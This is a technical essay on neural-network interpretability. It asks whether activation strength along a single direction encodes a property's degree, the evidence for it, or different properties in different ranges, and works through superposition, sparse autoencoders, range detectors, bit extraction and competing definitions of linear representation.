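# Magnitude-dependent meaning along a single activation direction

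## Directions, magnitudes and three things activation strength can mean

An artificial neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, with each layer computing a new list from the previous one. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Much of their work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a property of the input, such as text being in Arabic or an image containing fur, as a direction in the space of possible lists, and that distance along the direction measures how much of the property is present. The claim about distance can be wrong. An oven may have one dial that gives more heat the further it turns, and another that selects the light, grill and fan at successive positions. A direction in a network could in principle work like either dial, and we can't tell which from the direction's label.

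### Vectors, directions and strength

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an input position is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The main activation vector in a transformer is the state of the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

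The vector (3, 4) has a norm, or total length, of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A direction is a vector of length 1. The position of (3, 4) along a direction, also called its magnitude or activation strength along that direction, is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Along (1, 0) the position is 3. Along (0.6, 0.8) it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and along (0.8, −0.6) it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The vector's magnitude therefore depends on the direction, even though its norm is always 5.

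Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, writes any activation vector as the sum of a part along the chosen direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. For the vector (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the sum is 3 × (1, 0) + (0, 4). Changing the 3 to a 6 gives (6, 4), which doubles the strength along (1, 0) and leaves the remainder unchanged. Doubling the whole vector instead gives (6, 8). Many transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before the next block uses it, which makes (6, 8) identical to (3, 4) but leaves (6, 4) distinct from both.

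Later layers use the same dot product to measure position along a direction. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −2, the vector (3, 4) produces 5 − 2 = 3. The vector (0.6, 0.8), at position 1 along the same direction, produces 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. This neuron outputs 0 for every position at or below 2.

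The linear probe, the field's most common tool for testing whether an activation vector contains some piece of information, works similarly. It takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compares it with one threshold. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2.5, it accepts (3, 4), whose weighted sum is 5, and rejects (0.6, 0.8), whose weighted sum is 1. Because a single threshold divides a line into only two parts, no linear probe can accept position 3 while rejecting both 1 and 5. A linear probe would therefore miss a property if a network stored it only in the middle stretch of a direction.

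### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Networks seem to have far more features than dimensions, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores features on directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks. It describes several active features as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x its strength. One of the networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

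This overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a value of 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two directions. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. But at strength 4, the feature produces 1.24 along each neighbour, which looks just like a weak activation of that neighbour's own feature. Overlaps in a real model can be much smaller, but a small value along a direction may still be spillover from a strong feature nearby. Anyone who claims that weak activations have their own meaning has to rule this out.

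Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for separating overlapping features. *Math for AI safety* treats the underlying task as recovering a sparse list of feature values from a compressed measurement.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) writes the sum of two active features as y = f₁ + f₂. The difficulty is recovering the features from y.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

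x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a latent's decoder direction, each f is that latent's activation strength on this input, and b is a constant vector. The encoder computes the strengths by subtracting a bias from x, taking one weighted sum per latent, adding another bias and applying a ReLU. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalizes large strengths. The penalty keeps most latents at zero but can also distort the strengths of those that stay active.

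An example with three latents in two dimensions shows how the method works and where it fails. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the encoder uses the same numbers as weights, and every bias is zero. For the input (2, 0), the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU leaves strengths of 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If the feature on (1, 0) has strength 2 while the feature on (−0.5, 0.87) has strength 1, their sum is (1.5, 0.87). The encoder then returns 1.5, 0 and 0, which underestimates the first feature by a quarter and misses the second. A latent's strength is therefore an estimate, and it is accurate only when few overlapping features are active together.

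### Degree, evidence or identity

Suppose a latent has strength 1 on one input and strength 8 on another. The obvious interpretation is that the second input has more of some property. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept this for gradable properties such as weight, loudness and redness, where they expect magnitude to correlate with how much of the property the scene has.

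Many features, such as being Paris, don't come in degrees, though. For entities and non-gradable properties, Beckmann and Queloz read magnitude as an internal strength of representation, which is roughly how much evidence the input gives for the entity, or how salient the input makes it, for predicting the next token. A mention of the Seine might activate a Paris feature at strength 1 and the city's name might activate it at strength 8, but this wouldn't imply that the second text describes a city that is Paris to a greater degree.

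Both interpretations are forms of intensity coding, since a larger magnitude means more of the same property or stronger evidence for it. The literature often doesn't distinguish them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature's activation as a measure of "how strongly or to what extent" a pattern is present, which fits either interpretation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) include "intensity as scaling" in the definition of a linear representation. *Codebook Features* (2023), which proposes replacing continuous strengths with on/off codes, treats the ambiguity as a real difficulty because a larger magnitude could reflect more confidence that the feature is present or a stronger feature in the input. A feature's name doesn't always show which interpretation applies. For example, a latent for dangerous requests might activate more strongly when the request is more dangerous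 or when the text makes the danger clearer.

The remaining possibility is magnitude coding, in which different ranges of magnitude along one direction stand for different properties. *Codebook Features* gives a small example of how later computation could use such a code. The example computes three scores, x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, from the position x along a direction and selects the largest. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0.5, 0 and −4.5, so the first is selected. At x = 1.5 they are 1.5, 2 and 0.5, so the second is selected, and at x = 2.5 they are 2.5, 4 and 5.5, so the third is selected. Braun expects strength to scale ordered properties such as size and sentiment, but allows that magnitude might mean something else for categories such as languages or animals.

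The construction alone does not amount to magnitude coding, because the three outputs could be degrees of one property, such as cold, warm and hot. French, Basque and Korean would be distinct properties, since Basque is neither a stronger form of French nor a weaker form of Korean. Some cases, such as drizzle, rain and flood, will stay unclear, and a definition that left no room for them would not help much.

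### Observations that would separate them

Showing that a direction's meaning depends on magnitude requires two kinds of observation. Researchers need to sort natural inputs by their strength along the direction and look for what the inputs in each range have in common. They also need to intervene by changing only the strength and observing what later layers do.

| What strength means | Natural inputs, from weak to strong | Later layers, when strength alone changes |
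|---|---|---|
| Degree of a gradable property | The property is present throughout and increases | The output reflects more or less of that property |
| Evidence for a property without degrees | A growing share of inputs has the property; nothing else unites the weak ones | The same conclusion becomes more or less probable |
| A different property in each range | Each range has a coherent property of its own | One behaviour gives way to another as strength crosses a boundary |

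Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 25% of the tokens on which the latent is barely active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Even a faint activation seems to be evidence of Arabic, since it makes Arabic nearly two hundred times as likely as it is in general. But three quarters of the faintly activating tokens are something else. They may be a random assortment, in which case they are noise, or they may share a property, in which case the low range may have a meaning of its own. The percentages of Arabic can't show which is true.

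The same researchers also set the latent to zero on texts where it had been active. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, more so where the latent had been stronger. They show examples at high strengths and at about half those strengths, and the effect was the same in kind. This supports intensity coding in that part of the range, but not among barely active tokens, where it is in doubt. Also, in a one-layer model a latent adds to the output scores almost in proportion to its strength, so a larger effect from a stronger latent is close to guaranteed. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for the same claim in deeper models.

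Even when activations follow a clean pattern, natural inputs can leave their meaning ambiguous. Beckmann and Queloz describe a Golden Gate Bridge latent that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. It reached its highest strengths only when the bridge was present, but could activate weakly for similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. A weak activation might be weak evidence of the Golden Gate Bridge, or it might represent landmarks of that kind. Text about another San Francisco landmark is consistent with both interpretations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that a coffee latent's average activation rose across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to plainly about coffee, but a rising average could hide a separate meaning at low strength.

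Intervening at the weak level would be more informative. One could raise the bridge latent slightly in a neutral text and check whether the model's output shifts towards the Golden Gate Bridge or towards landmarks in general. The well-known experiment instead fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. That result is good evidence that the latent affects the output, but it doesn't help much in determining what small values mean.

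Large interventions may also push activations outside the range in which a direction represents the feature that researchers found there, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They scaled up all the activations in a hidden layer of an image classifier for a picture of a cougar, and the network classified it as a cheetah, although the vector's direction had not changed. In a fully linear network, the winning class would have stayed the same. But the experiment scaled every activation in the layer at once, and it gives no evidence that the network had learned to use larger values for cheetahs. A breakdown outside a direction's valid range differs from magnitude coding, which requires that both the smaller and larger magnitudes occur on ordinary inputs and that later computation treats them differently.

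Even a well-controlled intervention can miss magnitude-dependent meaning if it records too little. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) fitted a direction to the graded strength of medical evidence, added varying multiples of it to the residual stream, and compared the change in the model's stated certainty with the effect of random directions. The paper summarises the result as a single slope and draws no causal conclusion from it. A slope suits a question about more or less certainty, but it would average out any other behaviour that middling strengths produced.

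Researchers also have no accepted definition of an intensity feature. Some look for maximum activation and others for activation within a certain range. *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) reports perturbation experiments that seemed to count against intensity as the basis of features, but could not exclude it without an accepted definition. Researchers have to make predictions like those in the table before the experiment, because otherwise almost any result will fit.

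The question is when an activation's strength indicates which property is present and when it indicates only how intense that property is. Theory can show whether a network could use strength to encode identity, and whether the usual definitions of a linear representation allow it. Training small networks can show whether they ever learn such a code. Tests of tools such as SAEs can show how far to trust the strengths they measure. In trained models, researchers can observe which inputs produce weak and strong activations, and can change the strength to see whether later layers respond differently. Sensory neuroscience offers a comparison, because nervous systems must also recognize a smell or a sound whether it is faint or strong.

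## How thresholds can split one direction into several meanings

The simplest way to give one direction two meanings is to use positive values for one and negative values for the other. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress two features, x₁ and x₂, into a single number h and then recover both. One solution is h = x₁ − x₂, with ReLU(h) as the estimate of x₁ and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of x₂. If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, h is 0.7 and the estimates are 0.7 and 0. If the feature values are swapped, h is −0.7 and the estimates are 0 and 0.7. The ReLU removes the negative value that each feature produces in the other's readout, so the two interfere only when both are active. For example, if both are 1, h is 0, the same as when neither feature is present.

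Two features represented in opposite directions are called an antipodal pair. At 80% sparsity, one network learned two such pairs. In other trained networks, features that never occurred together also tended to end up in opposite directions.

In an antipodal pair, the sign of h indicates which feature is present and the distance from zero indicates how strong it is. Antipodal pairs are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis because a direction is a unit vector, so the two ends of a line count as two directions. Two features on the same side of zero are a harder case. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher whose comment accompanies the paper, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias terms. For features that were both important and often active, he found a solution with nearly equal weights of about 1/√2. Both estimates are then about (x₁ + x₂)/2,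 which reflects the features' total but not how much each contributed.

### Responding only to a middle range

Beckmann and Queloz describe activation functions as thresholds that divide a feature direction into regions. Isolating a middle region takes two thresholds and a subtraction.

The construction is easiest with the JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses as the activation function of a sparse autoencoder. A JumpReLU with threshold θ returns its input x when x is above θ and 0 when x is below θ. Subtracting a JumpReLU with threshold 2 from one with threshold 1 gives a function that is nonzero only between 1 and 2. At x = 1.5 the outputs are 1.5 and 0, so the difference is 1.5. At x = 2.5 both outputs are 2.5, so the difference is 0.

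Ordinary ReLUs can do the same job with three units:

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)

This function starts to rise at 1, turns down at 1.5 and reaches zero at 2, where the last term stops the descent. For a general range from a to b, the middle term switches on at the midpoint. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, give a flat-topped version, which needs two successive layers of ReLUs:

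ReLU(1 − ReLU((a − x)/ε)) + ReLU(1 − ReLU((x − b)/ε)) − 1

It equals 1 from a to b and drops to 0 within ε outside that range. The table compares the three detectors for the range from 1 to 2, with ε = 0.1.

| x | JumpReLU difference | Three ReLUs | Flat-topped detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
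| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The JumpReLU difference grows with x inside its range, so later layers could use the range to identify a property and the position within it to measure the property's intensity. The flat-topped detector does not preserve the position. Its sharp edges require a small ε and therefore large weights, which make the output sensitive to small disturbances near an edge. With ε = 0.1, a disturbance of 0.1 there can switch the output from 0 to 1.

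No single ReLU neuron can act as a range detector, because its output never falls as its input rises. In a related result, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that giving a linear probe a bias and an increasing activation function leaves their lower bound on the number of dimensions unchanged. If the neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the weighted sum inside it must already be larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a plain threshold on that sum would work as well. The proof doesn't cover detectors whose response rises and then falls. *Statistical mechanics of lossy data compression using a non-monotonic perceptron* notes that such a response can greatly increase the storage capacity of a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. This capacity is the number of labelled examples the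 neuron can fit, not the number of features a layer can hold.

### The verdict depends on the readout

*Readout Representation* (2025) defines representation relative to a readout. An activation h represents a signal s if the chosen readout returns s when applied to h. By this definition, activations of 1.5 and 2.5 along a direction represent the same thing under a linear probe with its threshold at 1, but different things under a detector for the range from 1 to 2.

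A classifier that picks the largest of several scores, as in the *Codebook Features* example, can also separate them without a range detector. A language model's output has this form, with one score for each possible next token. With the scores 0, x − 1 and 2x − 3, the first class has the largest score below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2. A fourth score of 3x − 6 would add a boundary at 3.

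The second class's score, x − 1, rises steadily with x. It is higher at x = 2.5 than at x = 1.5, and the class loses at 2.5 only because the third class's score has grown faster. A researcher who plotted only the second score against x would see a straight line and might conclude that x represents the intensity of one property. They would have to compare the scores to see that the winning class changes.

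This readout can't assign one class to both small and large values and another to the middle, because each class's score is a straight line, and a straight line can be the highest of several over only one unbroken interval. The highest score may also be only slightly above the others. At x = 1.5 the scores are 0, 0.5 and 0, and a softmax gives the second class a probability of only 45%. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises that to 99%.

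Garg and colleagues show that even when a network stores its features as ordinary directions, the number of dimensions it needs depends on the readout. For a layer that stores m features, with at most k active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the readout is unrestricted. A linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

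A second dimension can remove the need for a range detector. If the points 1, 2 and 3 are moved from a line to an arc, at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the sums of their entries become 1, 1.4 and 1, so a linear probe with a threshold at 1.2 isolates the middle point. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in a trained language model that tracks how many characters a line of text already contains. The model represents the count along a curve, and ten features each respond to their own range of counts. On one word, two of the active features covered counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65. The model spread the count over several directions, even though a character count seems ideally suited to intensity coding on a single line.

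### Packing two features into one number

Suppose A and B are two unrelated yes-or-no features, each equal to 0 or 1, and a network stores both at one position x = A + 2B. Each of the four combinations then has a different position.

| A | B | x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

A threshold on x at 1.5 recovers B. No single threshold on x recovers A, because A is present when x is 1 or 3 and absent when x is 0 or 2. But once the network has computed B, it can subtract 2B from x. The result is 0 or 1, and a threshold at 0.5 recovers A.

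*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes two strengths of linear representation. A feature has a weak linear representation if one threshold on a weighted sum separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. It has an ε-linear representation if a weighted sum plus a constant reproduces its value on every input with an error of at most ε. B meets the weak standard, and its best linear estimate, 0.5x − 0.25, is off by 0.25 at all four positions. A fails the weak standard, and its best linear estimate is a constant 0.5, which contains no information about A. If two features have ε-linear representations with a small ε, one layer of neurons can compute whether both are present, or whether at least one is, and leave the answer in an equally usable form. This isn't guaranteed for features that have only weak linear representations.

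A ReLU network can do this subtraction. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) provides two functions, each with a steep ramp in place of an ideal jump. Dividing x by 4 turns the four positions into 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The first function returns 0 below its ramp and 1 from 0.5 upwards, which gives B. Doubling these values gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The second function leaves values below its ramp unchanged and subtracts 1 from values of 1 or more, giving 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Applying the first function to these results gives A.

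Repeating these steps can unpack a longer list. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the general technique, bit extraction, as an encoder that writes a string of digits as one real number and a ReLU network that recovers them. Bartlett and colleagues use it to build a network in which a single first-layer unit outputs a number whose m binary digits are m arbitrary labels. Later layers read the leading r digits, remove them and repeat with the rest. Each round uses 5 layers and 5 × 2ʳ + r + 1 units, which is 12 units when r = 1 and 85 when r = 4. If the arithmetic is exact, the strength of one unit's activation can therefore carry as many unrelated labels as the designer wants. This is a pure form of magnitude coding, though Bartlett and colleagues built it to measure how many sets of labels a network of a given size can produce.

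The lowest digit is the hardest to read. In the example, that digit is A, and a single hidden layer can also recover it without first subtracting 2B. The function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 at the four positions. But with m features, the lowest digit alternates across 2ᵐ positions, so the function needs at least 2ᵐ − 2 bends, and each ReLU in a single hidden layer adds only one. With ten features, the layer would need at least 1,022 units. For a network with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues prove that m can grow no faster than L log(W/L). Depth helps far more than width because each layer can work on the remainder from earlier layers.

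Graded values can share a line too. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets round down to a whole number. With Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, the formula gives t = (1 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.47. Multiplying t by 3 gives 1.4. The whole part, 1, shows that x was in the middle third, and the fractional part, 0.4, is y. So the range that t falls in identifies the level of x, and the position of t within that range gives the intensity of y.

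### Levels that collide

All these codes depend on each feature contributing a fixed amount. If three features have levels 1, 2 and 3 and more than one can be active, the first two together produce the same value as the third alone. Levels of 1, 2 and 4 give every combination a different sum, but they extend the range to 7.

No choice of levels prevents collisions caused by repetition. If two layers both add feature A to the residual stream while B is absent, x = A + 2B becomes 2, which a later layer would read as B without A. The same happens if A is active once at double strength. If A had its own direction, doubling it would only produce a stronger A. Magnitude coding loses this tolerance and leaves much less room to represent how strongly a feature is active. It is more plausible for properties that exclude each other, such as the language of a passage, because only one level needs to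 be written at a time.

### The price in noise

Even without collisions, levels have to be far enough apart for a later layer to distinguish them. Suppose neighbouring levels are a distance D apart, the readout puts its thresholds halfway between them, and the network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The readout misreads an interior level when the noise exceeds D/2 in either direction, which happens with probability

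2Q(D/(2s))

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The lowest and highest levels have only one neighbour and half this error rate.

| Spacing D | Chance of misreading an interior level | Levels that fit between 0 and 24s |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | 32% | 13 |
| 4s | 4.6% | 7 |
| 6s | 0.27% | 5 |

An error can damage more than one feature. In the A + 2B code, a small disturbance that moves the activation from level 1 to level 2 turns "A only" into "B only", making the values of both features wrong.

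Giving each feature its own direction requires much smaller activations than packing them all into one. Ten yes-or-no features on ten perpendicular directions, each at strength 0 or D, produce a vector with a norm of at most √10 × D, or about 3.2D. Putting the same ten features on one line requires a position for each of their 1,024 combinations, and at a spacing of D those positions extend to 1,023D.

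The most obvious source of noise is interference from superposition. Garg and colleagues analyse random directions in d dimensions whose entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions is an average of d random signs, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so in 1,000 dimensions it is typically about 0.03. If k other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). For ten such features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.1, and a spacing of 0.4 would give an error rate of 4.6%.

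But if the other directions also carry levels, their larger values cause more interference. Suppose every active feature is equally likely to be at D, 2D or 3D. The mean squared strength is then (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, times D². In 1,000 dimensions, this allows a spacing of 4s with up to 13 other active features, compared with 62 if active features always have strength D. Making D larger everywhere doesn't help, because the interference grows in the same proportion. These figures assume random directions, and a trained network could do better by making the directions of features that often occur together closer to orthogonal. Still, interference limits both superposition and magnitude coding, so a network that relies heavily on one has less room to use the other.

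### Features that nearly share a direction

Two features can point in almost the same direction without a network using magnitude to distinguish them. Garg and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 9. They give each feature a vector that represents it and another that serves as its linear probe, and add a large component common to all the representation vectors and a different large component common to all the probes. A version in four dimensions takes only a few numbers:

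- Feature 1 has representation (1, 0, 10, 0) and probe (1, 0, 0, 10).
- Feature 2 has representation (0, 1, 10, 0) and probe (0, 1, 0, 10).

The two representations have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Yet each probe returns 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. If both features are active, the activation is (1, 1, 20, 0), and both probes still return 1. The position along the common direction is 10 with either feature alone and 20 with both, so it depends on the total activity, and only the small private entries identify which feature is active. High similarity between two of a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions is therefore not evidence of magnitude coding, since a small difference in direction may be all that distinguishes the features.

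Proposition 11 shows what the trick costs. If every representation and probe has a norm of at most γ, and the probes' errors stay below ε, the cosine similarity between two representations can't exceed

εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the limit is about 0.15. As ε approaches zero at unit norm, different features have to be perpendicular and each probe has to line up with its own feature. But the limit loosens quickly as the norms grow. At γ = 1.1 it is already 0.59, and in the four-dimensional example, where the norms are about 10, it excludes almost nothing. Scaling feature 1's representation down to a norm of 1 shrinks the private entry that identifies it to about 0.1, so the noise has to be correspondingly small. Pressure to keep a network's vectors short and its readouts reliable would therefore favor clearly different directions for different features.

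### What training would have to find

These constructions prove that ReLU networks can store and use several meanings along one direction. But a designer picks the weights in each one, and gradient descent, which improves a network by many small adjustments, might never reach the same solution. Elhage and colleagues thought networks were unlikely to use such codes pervasively, because most of a network's computation is linear, so it would have to decompress a value before doing much with it. Compression and decompression also need steep ramps in matching places, which may be hard to learn in small steps. Elhage and colleagues estimated that compressing and decompressing two values with Z = 3 takes 36 neurons in total.

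Their evidence on whether the savings could outweigh that drawback is mixed. On uniformly random values, the packed code reconstructed its two inputs more accurately than keeping one of them or storing their average, even with ramps as wide as 0.1. But that test used one dimension and features that were always active, and superposition offers little under those conditions. They expected superposition to do better than the packed code in large models, but described this as intuition.

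A trained toy network gives some support to their expectation. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the network approximates the ReLU of each input feature through a shared hidden layer, and each feature has a codeword, the set of hidden neurons it activates strongly. The experimenters transplanted the activation strengths produced by one feature onto the codeword neurons of another, for every pair with codewords of equal length. The output always matched the feature whose neurons were active, regardless of which feature supplied the strengths, so training had produced an identity code. However, the large values in these codewords were all similar, at 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so there were no distinct levels to transplant. The result shows that this network didn't use magnitude coding, but training on other tasks might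 still produce it, and at least one small recurrent network has learned to recover a stored sequence by subtracting one item after another.

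## Whether definitions of linear representation can include magnitude coding

The A + 2B code is a counterexample to some versions of the linear representation hypothesis but not others. It exactly satisfies versions that describe how a network combines features, but violates those that describe what happens when a feature gets stronger or how easily a later layer can recover the feature.

### Definitions based on addition

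Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space and combine as the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. On a single line, feature A can have the vector 1 and feature B the vector 2, so the sum exactly represents neither feature, A alone, B alone and both as 0, 1, 2 and 3. But A and B then have the same direction, and the definition doesn't specify whether two features may share one.

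Later restatements also describe how features enter the activation but not how a later layer recovers them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) writes it as a matrix equation, z = Mc, where c lists the concept values and z is the activation. For A + 2B, M is the row (1, 2), and A and B can be recovered only because each is 0 or 1.

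Other definitions compare pairs of inputs that differ in one concept. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three notions:

- Linear separability means that a linear probe can tell a concept's values apart.
- Directional linearity means that changing the concept from one value to another always moves the activation by some multiple of one vector.
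- Additive linearity means that the change always adds exactly the same vector.

If one direction encodes two binary features, A and B, as the activation A + 2B, then turning A on always adds 1 and turning B on always adds 2. The code is therefore additively linear, which is stricter than directional linearity. But A is off at 0 and 2 and on at 1 and 3, so it is not linearly separable. A linear probe can therefore fail to read a concept even when its concept vector is perfectly consistent.

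Sonthalia and colleagues measured consistency in 46 image encoders by the cosine similarity between changes in representation. They grouped images into regimes, such as handwritten digits and raised fingers. The change from two to three had a detectable direction within every regime of every encoder, but only 46.9% of comparisons between regimes showed a shared direction. A + 2B would get a perfect score on this measure, because adding A shifts the activation in the same direction whether or not B is present. Cosine similarity doesn't measure the only thing that B changes, which is the threshold for A (0.5 without B and 2.5 with it).

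*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) discusses a condition called cone-linearity, which also requires every change to point the same way. The code A + 2B meets this condition. Suppose instead that A alone is at 1, B alone is at 3, and the two together are at 2. Turning A on then adds 1 without B and subtracts 1 with B, so cone-linearity fails. Directional linearity still holds because it allows negative multiples. Addition fails as well, since 1 + 3 is not 2. Definitions based on addition therefore include some magnitude codes and exclude others.

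### What scaling adds

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, revisited the definition in Anthropic's July 2024 update. He thought it had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He gave two criteria for mathematical linearity. The first, composition as addition, is that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a stronger or weaker feature is represented by a longer or shorter version of the same vector.

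A + 2B fails the scaling criterion because doubling A's vector gives B's. Doubling B's vector gives 4, and a decoder that detects B and subtracts 2 is left with 2, so it wrongly reports A as well.

| Requirement | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors | Met | Met |
| Turning the feature on always adds the same vector | Met (+1) | Met (+2) |
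| A longer vector means more of the same feature | Not met: doubling gives B | Not met: doubling adds a false A |
| One threshold shows whether the feature is present | Not met | Met |
| A linear function recovers the feature's value | Not met: errors of 0.5 | Roughly: errors of 0.25 |

One could fairly object to using a purely binary code as a counterexample, because A and B are yes-or-no features with no intensity to scale. If A never occurs at double strength on real inputs, the scaling criterion cannot be tested. The objection is weaker for the code that Elhage and colleagues built from two graded values. In that code, t ≈ 0.47 stands for x in its middle third and y = 0.4. Doubling t gives about 0.93, which stands for x in its top third and y = 0.8, so scaling changes the level of x as well as the intensity of y.

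The criterion matters because much interpretability work relies on it. Olah expected most methods to work with little change after the discovery of multidimensional features, but thought a failure of mathematical linearity would reopen basic questions, including how to interpret weights. A weight of 0.5 between two layers normally passes on half as much of a feature. In the A + 2B code, where A has magnitude 1 and B has magnitude 2, the same weight turns B into A. Researchers have also proposed trained networks as counterexamples, including a small recurrent network. *Order by Scale* reports that relative magnitude carries information about order in a small attention-only transformer.

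Olah tentatively suggested a third criterion, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. He was unsure how to formalize it or whether it belonged in the definition. For well-separated one-dimensional features, this criterion follows from the other two, but A and B aren't separated. Adding it would exclude A even if the definition dropped scaling.

But readability can't replace the other criteria. A page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes a toy code for coloured shapes. A linear probe would predict "red" from this code even though, according to the page, the code has no red feature.

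Olah's criteria also allow features with several dimensions. Each point on such a feature forms a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes only the intensity, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* applies this view to the character counts in its line-breaking model and states that every feature has a magnitude dimension. It treats the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the count, and the activation's length within the curve's subspace as the confidence in that estimate.

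This is a good example for defenders of the scaling criterion, because the model had an ordered quantity to represent and used angle to identify its values. In one test, the researchers replaced the activation in a six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count, which changed where the model broke the line. That supports their account of how the model identifies the count, but it doesn't test whether length represents confidence, which would require changing the length at a fixed angle.

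### Counting dimensions and counting features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input in some set. The feature is reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into lower-dimensional parts that vary independently or never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. By their tests, the circle on which GPT-2 arranges the days of the week is probably irreducible.

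These definitions admit A + 2B. Engels and colleagues give an example of a one-dimensional feature that assigns each integer token its value, and a feature could equally assign each input the number A + 2B. This feature is irreducible even if A and B are statistically independent, because a one-dimensional feature has no lower-dimensional parts. The test can find simpler features inside a space of several dimensions but not two features that share one dimension.

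If A and B count as two features, the code does not fit the superposition hypothesis as Engels and colleagues restate it, because the vectors of different features have to be nearly perpendicular and those of A and B are parallel. Whether the code fits the definition therefore depends on whether the researcher counted A and B as one feature or two before applying it.

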